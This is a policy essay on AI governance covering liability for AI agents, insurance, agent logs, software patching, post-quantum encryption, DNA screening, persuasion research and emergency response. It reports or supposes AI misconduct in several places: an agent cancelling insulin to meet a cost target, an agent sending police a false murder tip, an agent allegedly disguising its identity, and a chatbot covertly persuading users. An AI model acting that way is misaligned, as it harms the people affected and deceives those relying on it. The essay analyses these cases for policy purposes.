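Some people see no need for special policy yet, and they have decent evidence. Unemployment is low, and in August Goldman found that AI's effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Even Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact in US data as of July, according to Fortune (2026). Employers have also adapted to earlier technologies by creating work nobody had predicted, and subsidizing existing jobs could slow that adaptation.

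This argument is strong against a universal basic income or a token tax today, but weaker against wage insurance for older workers. Wage insurance helped people whose jobs had gone overseas, and it would be useful even if AI had no effect on jobs. The United States has had no such program for new applicants since 2022. Congress could restart it for all causes of job loss and randomly vary the minimum age between states to test whether it also helps people in their thirties and forties.

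The argument for waiting is weakest for repairs to the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, many states took months to put emergency extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars improperly. States cannot replace these systems in the few weeks between a wave of layoffs and the first missed rent payment.

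## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

People injured by an AI system usually have to prove in court who was responsible. Liability law determines when they can make someone else pay, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. The Trump administration prefers this approach to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

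### One canceled delivery, three kinds of claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to schedule its couriers, and a manager tells it to cut delivery costs by 10%. To do so, the agent cancels the most expensive delivery on one rural route, a refrigerated box of insulin. The customer runs out, falls seriously ill and gets a hospital bill for $40,000. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the manager is the user, and the AI company that built the agent is the developer.

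To prove negligence, the customer must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. Her case against the pharmacy is strong, because letting software cancel prescriptions without a human check looks careless. The manager may have been careless too, but employers are normally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. If the pharmacy warned her in time to buy insulin elsewhere, she might get less money or, in some states, nothing.

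A claim against the developer would be harder for her to win. She would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for this problem or built in a safeguard, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. The developer will reply that the pharmacy chose to let the agent cancel orders.

Product liability law makes companies liable for harm caused by defective products. In the United States, a victim can base a claim on a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible. One was feasible here, because the agent could have been designed to ask before canceling anything marked as medicine. But the developer may argue that software sold by subscription is a service, and these rules generally do not cover services.

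Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must pay for any injuries it causes. American courts have mostly reserved the doctrine for dangerous animals and activities such as blasting, so extending it to AI agents would probably take a new law. Legislators would have to decide whether that law makes the developer or the pharmacy liable.

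| Claim | What the customer must prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct caused her injury | The pharmacy |
| Product liability | A defect in the agent caused her injury | The developer |
| Strict liability | The agent's action caused her injury | Whichever company the law names |

### What courts have decided so far

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simple version of the problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Its decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to the pharmacy.

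The leading American case against a developer is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The hiring case against Workday is still open and may clarify when a software vendor is liable for decisions its customers make with its product.

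These cases leave a gap when an agent harms a stranger without being instructed to. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if no person wanted the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that a person would be prosecuted for, and that today's law might hold nobody responsible (quoted by Stanciuc). The gap matters less to the insulin customer, because negligence does not require intent, than to a company whose servers an agent has entered even though the agent's developer and operator took ordinary precautions.

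The administration's approach depends on these same laws. In October 2026 its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not. But legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). There are also few precedents on how careful a developer must be.

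### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, even if customers subscribe to it, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date, and older software if an update changes it substantially. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

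The insulin customer would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once she shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

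The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. If the agent had canceled a passport delivery and the customer had missed a week's paid work abroad, the directive would not cover her lost pay.

It would also seldom apply to the pharmacy, which used the agent but did not make it. To sue the pharmacy, she would have to rely on national law, which often requires proving negligence. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's behavior. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect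 of agreement.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how accidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. Several members of the European Parliament say the accidents exposed gaps in the law, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act may prevent some accidents, but its fines go to public budgets, so even perfect enforcement would not compensate people who are injured.

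### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's ability to hack, which is close to a negligence standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies.

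Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act, one of the three main bills on frontier models, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim and colleagues). The insulin customer would probably count as a third party, since she had no contract with the developer. It is less clear whether the cancellation was unintended. The agent made deliveries cheaper, as the manager had asked, but the manager surely did not mean to cut off someone's insulin. If a developer could avoid liability by showing that its agent had followed the literal instruction, the clause would not cover some of the most likely accidents.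 Legislators should specify in the final text whose intentions count. The bill's sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs), which would punish the developer but not necessarily compensate the customer.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use. In return, developers would have to disclose their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A doctor could then choose tools more carefully, but would also bear more of the risk from faults that only the developer can fix.

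### Making developers bear the whole risk

Weil's proposal, first published in 2024, combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He argues that negligence law is a poor fit because nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe. A developer can take every known precaution, release a model that is still risky and leave its victims to bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay, so it would have a reason to look for new precautions or delay the release. A court would not have to decide which precaution the developer should have taken.

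Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, because a developer that gives a model away cannot supervise its users or charge them for the risk. He also thinks strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a pharmacy's mistakes might prefer to run the delivery service itself, so that it can control how the agent works. The pharmacy might also become less careful if the developer always paid. Courts could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer.

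Strict liability alone cannot deter a disaster that would cost more than the developer could pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion sells a model with a fault that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million.

Weil would make up the missing $950 million through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. They would add $95 million to the $10 million award for each of the ten smaller accidents. The company would then have a financial reason to fix the fault before it caused a disaster.

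American law makes this difficult. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The award in the example is already at about that limit. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the award would have to be 95 times the loss. Juries would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. And the method fails if the disaster comes first, or if the smaller accidents have different causes.

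Compulsory insurance would help with smaller developers that might go bankrupt after one bad accident. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities, and insurers would have their own reasons to demand safeguards. But insurers could not cover a $1 trillion loss either, since natural disasters worldwide cost them about $140 billion in 2024.

A nuclear accident can also cause more damage than operators and their insurers can pay for. American operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. If damage from an American accident exceeded the limit, Congress would decide how to compensate victims. An AI disaster on that scale would also leave victims dependent on the government, so preventing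 one would depend largely on testing and release rules.

### Insurers with little to go on

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and some are reluctant to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI. If the pharmacy's policy has such a clause, the pharmacy may have to pay the customer itself. If her claim were much larger, a small pharmacy could go bankrupt before paying her.

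Other insurers see AI as a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering coverage for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them, which gives developers a reason to fix faults.

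The price of insuring an AI agent is mostly guesswork. A car insurer knows from millions of past claims that, say, 5% of a group of drivers will crash each year at an average cost of $8,000, so it needs about $400 per driver plus expenses. For an AI agent, an insurer might have records from 200 companies that used it for a year without a serious accident. The true risk could still be as high as 1.5% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. If an accident would cost $10 million, the right premium could be from almost nothing to $150,000, and the next model update could make that range wrong.

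AI accidents may also happen all at once. Car crashes are mostly independent of one another, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and a bad update could affect them all on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of claims.

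Shared records of accidents and near misses would help insurers set prices, but wouldn't protect them from many large claims at once. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress passed a law in 2002 that required them to offer coverage and had the government share the largest losses. A similar law could keep AI insurance available, but if developers paid nothing for the government's share, taxpayers would subsidize the riskiest developers.

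### Identifiers and logs for agents

Courts and insurers need to know what an agent did and why. An activity log can record the agent's instructions, the data it read, its actions and any human approvals. In the insulin case, a log showing that the manager had told the agent never to touch medical parcels would point to a fault in the agent. If nobody had marked the parcel as medicine, or if a supervisor had approved the cancellation, the pharmacy would look more responsible.

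Someone also has to read the logs. One of Anthropic's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company told the authorities only months later. It apparently discovered the incident while reviewing its agents' logs (Kahn).

With an identifier, the police would have known whose agent had sent the tip. Like a license plate, it would show a website or another agent which company is responsible and perhaps which version of the model is running. Companies already disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer.

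The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and deployers must generally store them for at least six months. For most listed uses, these duties begin in December 2027, and scheduling couriers is not a listed use. Deployers could also delete the logs before a victim sues, because the revised Product Liability Directive generally gives victims three years to sue after learning of the injury, its cause and who is responsible.

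Keeping complete logs for that long would create a serious privacy risk. The pharmacy agent's log would show which medicines thousands of people take and where they live, and a hacker could steal it. The pharmacy could delete most of the personal details after a few months and keep only the times, actions, approvals and model version. If someone reported an injury, it would preserve the full record of that delivery, but this would not help a victim who discovered the cause after the details were deleted. Because the pharmacy might also be tempted to alter a damaging log, it could regularly send an outside company a digital fingerprint of its logs, which would reveal later changes but not the contents.

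Identifiers need similar limits. If every agent carried a permanent number tied to its user, websites could follow that person across the internet. A safer identifier would name the company that operates the agent, and that company would reveal the user only under a court order. Criminals would remove or forge identifiers, especially on models they run themselves. But a bank or pharmacy could refuse to let unidentified agents move money or change prescriptions.

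## How can society be made harder to damage with AI?

Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers can remove its safeguards and ignore rules on licensing and identification. They also seldom have the money to compensate their victims. Resilience means limiting the harm that an attack or failure can do, whichever model is involved. A hospital that installs security updates promptly and keeps offline copies of its records is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI.

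The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months, so a company that withholds a dangerous model mostly delays public access to similar capabilities. This is why Kapoor and colleagues put resilience at the center of their program. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

Attackers can exploit a software flaw until the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it. With AI, both attackers and defenders can now find flaws much faster. Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can see what changed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

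Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to test and install a patch, and attackers need 45 days to work out an attack from it. The hospital is then exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, even though the software company fixed the flaw just as quickly.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with another Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

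Progress has been slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

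The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Some of the 4,458 may be false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling anyone. Duplicate reports also inflated the earlier totals, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). However, a released patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not count those users.

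A shortage of people causes most of the delay. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

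The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. It may still be better at exploiting them, since Britain's AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the company has not altered its account. But none of these figures measure how many attacks the head start prevented.

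Anthropic also chose who got early access, and the US agency that helps defend hospitals and power grids was still waiting for it weeks later. A government could instead agree with developers on a list of essential defenders before the next such model arrives.

Governments can also speed up patching. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain widely used open-source software. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as they support a product, normally at least five years. Updates must install automatically by default where that is practical, though a hospital may have to test them on medical equipment first. Strong login checks and separate networks for critical machines help protect systems even when no patch exists.

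Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed.

### The slow replacement of encryption

Some defenses take much longer to put in place than a software patch. Banks and websites rely on encryption methods such as RSA, which is secure because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could factor them. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later, a risk known as "harvest now, decrypt later" (The Hacker News, 2026). A medical record that must stay secret until 2046 is therefore already at risk.

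Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST asked researchers for candidate methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Organizations must now find everywhere they use the old methods, including in equipment that is hard to update, and replace those methods without breaking anything.

In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target. President Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), brought the deadline forward for the most important federal systems. Britain's NCSC and the European Commission have set similar dates:

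| | Most important systems | Other dates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures | Federal contractors by the end of 2030, under a rule that officials must first propose |
| Britain | 2031 | Migration plans by 2028, all systems by 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 for critical infrastructure | All member states to start by the end of 2026 |

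The American deadlines do not bind private owners of power grids or hospitals unless they are federal contractors. Agencies only have to help them plan.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind some of the new standards, which use lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. For one family of lattices, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. This is much slower than cryptographers had expected it to grow. But NIST's standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components. At the sizes in use, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical.

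The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack will probably improve soon. The group still advises organizations to keep switching from the old methods, because a quantum computer could break them much more easily.

More worryingly, the NSA (America's codebreaking agency) and two other US agencies said in a joint statement two days later that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to switch faster, and suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap where they could not yet switch. The next day NIST urged all organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

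The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

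Withholding the details may keep them from attackers, but it also makes planning harder. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that companies are working from rumors, many of them about the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects much of the web. He fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems offline.

Officials could call for speed because replacement standards already existed. If NIST had started work on them in 2026 and taken as long as it did, the first would not have arrived until 2034. The new methods may eventually need replacing too. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that in July Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. CIRG therefore recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap one method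 for another, which would be useful even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Screening these orders is meant to keep customers from getting the genes for dangerous viruses or toxins without a legitimate reason. Software compares each order with sequences known to be dangerous. If it finds a match, a specialist checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and the company can refuse the order or alert the authorities. These checks work the same way whether the customer got their information from a chatbot or a textbook.

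Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which says it represents about 80% of the market, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Other suppliers can save money by not screening. In a 2023 test with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT placed orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Suppliers also rarely share information about suspicious customers, and buyers who make DNA with machines in their own laboratories may bypass suppliers' checks.

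AI can create new gaps in existing safeguards. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed the genes for them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. They warned suppliers before publishing, and updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update protects only the suppliers that install it.

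Legal duties to screen orders for synthetic DNA are weak. A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a US bill to do the same in early 2026. A rule for all suppliers would remove the advantage of skipping the checks, especially if inspectors placed secret test orders as the MIT researchers did.

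### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Screening matters more if AI also makes the laboratory work easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling parts of the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

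Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, though. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered the chance) to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

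The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn beginners into capable virologists in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A repeat would need roughly 600 participants to raise that chance to 80%.

The result also does not carry over to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or to trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Governments could fund a larger trial with each new generation of models, though eight weeks of laboratory work is slow compared with the pace of releases.

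### Persuasion and fraud

Two experiments in 2026 suggest that AI is very persuasive when it argues openly and much less so when it hides its aim. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

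Outside an experiment, a propagandist must first get people to have that conversation, and many would close the chat. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if a popular assistant influenced all its users this way. Outside researchers could check for this by regularly asking the main assistants about disputed policies and publishing the answers.

Labeling AI-written content is a popular defense with little evidence behind it. When Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told readers that AI had written a policy argument, most believed the label, but it did not make the argument less persuasive. Short videos about manipulation techniques worked a little better. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran them as YouTube advertisements and found that viewers tested within a day were about 5% better at recognizing the techniques.

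AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and no rival chatbot was arguing the other side.

A bank can guard against fraud by delaying an unusual payment and calling the customer on a number it already has, even if its customers are no harder to persuade. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped one bank with early access stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

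### Who would take charge in an emergency?

American plans for responding to cyberattacks would cover part of an AI emergency. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims recover, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence from the spy agencies. In a major incident, they form a joint group.

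In June 2024 CISA ran the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Because of staff cuts at CISA, a plan from 2024 may depend on people who no longer work there. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

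These plans suit an incident in which someone hacks an AI system or uses one to hack others. They do not settle who could order a company to switch off a model that is itself causing damage. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act could settle this, but it is only a draft. If the model were open-weight and already running on thousands of computers, officials would have to rely on cloud companies to cut off the machines they host, and on hospitals and utilities to disconnect their own systems and keep working.

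Officials may also not know who or what is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise in which people playing the president's security advisers faced this problem during a wave of cyberattacks. Threatening retaliation might deter a foreign government, but it would be useless against an AI system acting on its own and dangerous if officials blamed the wrong attacker.

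The encryption warnings of December 2026 were a small test of coordination. The NSA knew the details but would not release them, NIST published a short statement that named no algorithms, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discovery to the NSA. Banks and software companies needed one official source to tell them what to replace first. Governments could, at little cost, decide in advance which agency will do that and rehearse it with the companies.

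### Can resilience keep up with attackers?

Skeptics argue that defense is harder than attack because a single remaining gap is enough to let an attacker in. AI makes this worse for organizations with old equipment and few staff. But software makers can run the same models as attackers on their code before release, and they can read source code that attackers may not have. Mozilla's results suggest that a well-staffed team can keep up. A small hospital probably cannot, so it also needs to limit how far an intruder can get and practice treating patients without its computers.

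The worst cases are harder to defend against. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from the published genome to authorization. Governments and drug companies want to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic, but a fast-spreading virus could circle the world sooner. Stockpiles of good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of wastewater could slow it in the meantime. They would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if nobody uses AI to make a weapon.

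Several imperfect defenses can together prevent most of the harm. If safeguards on models stopped 80% of attempts, DNA screening stopped 80% of the rest, and a faster response halved the damage, only 2% of the expected harm would remain. This assumes that the defenses fail independently, but an attacker skilled enough to get past one may well get past the next. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, even 2% is a lot, so the most capable models still need to be tested before release.
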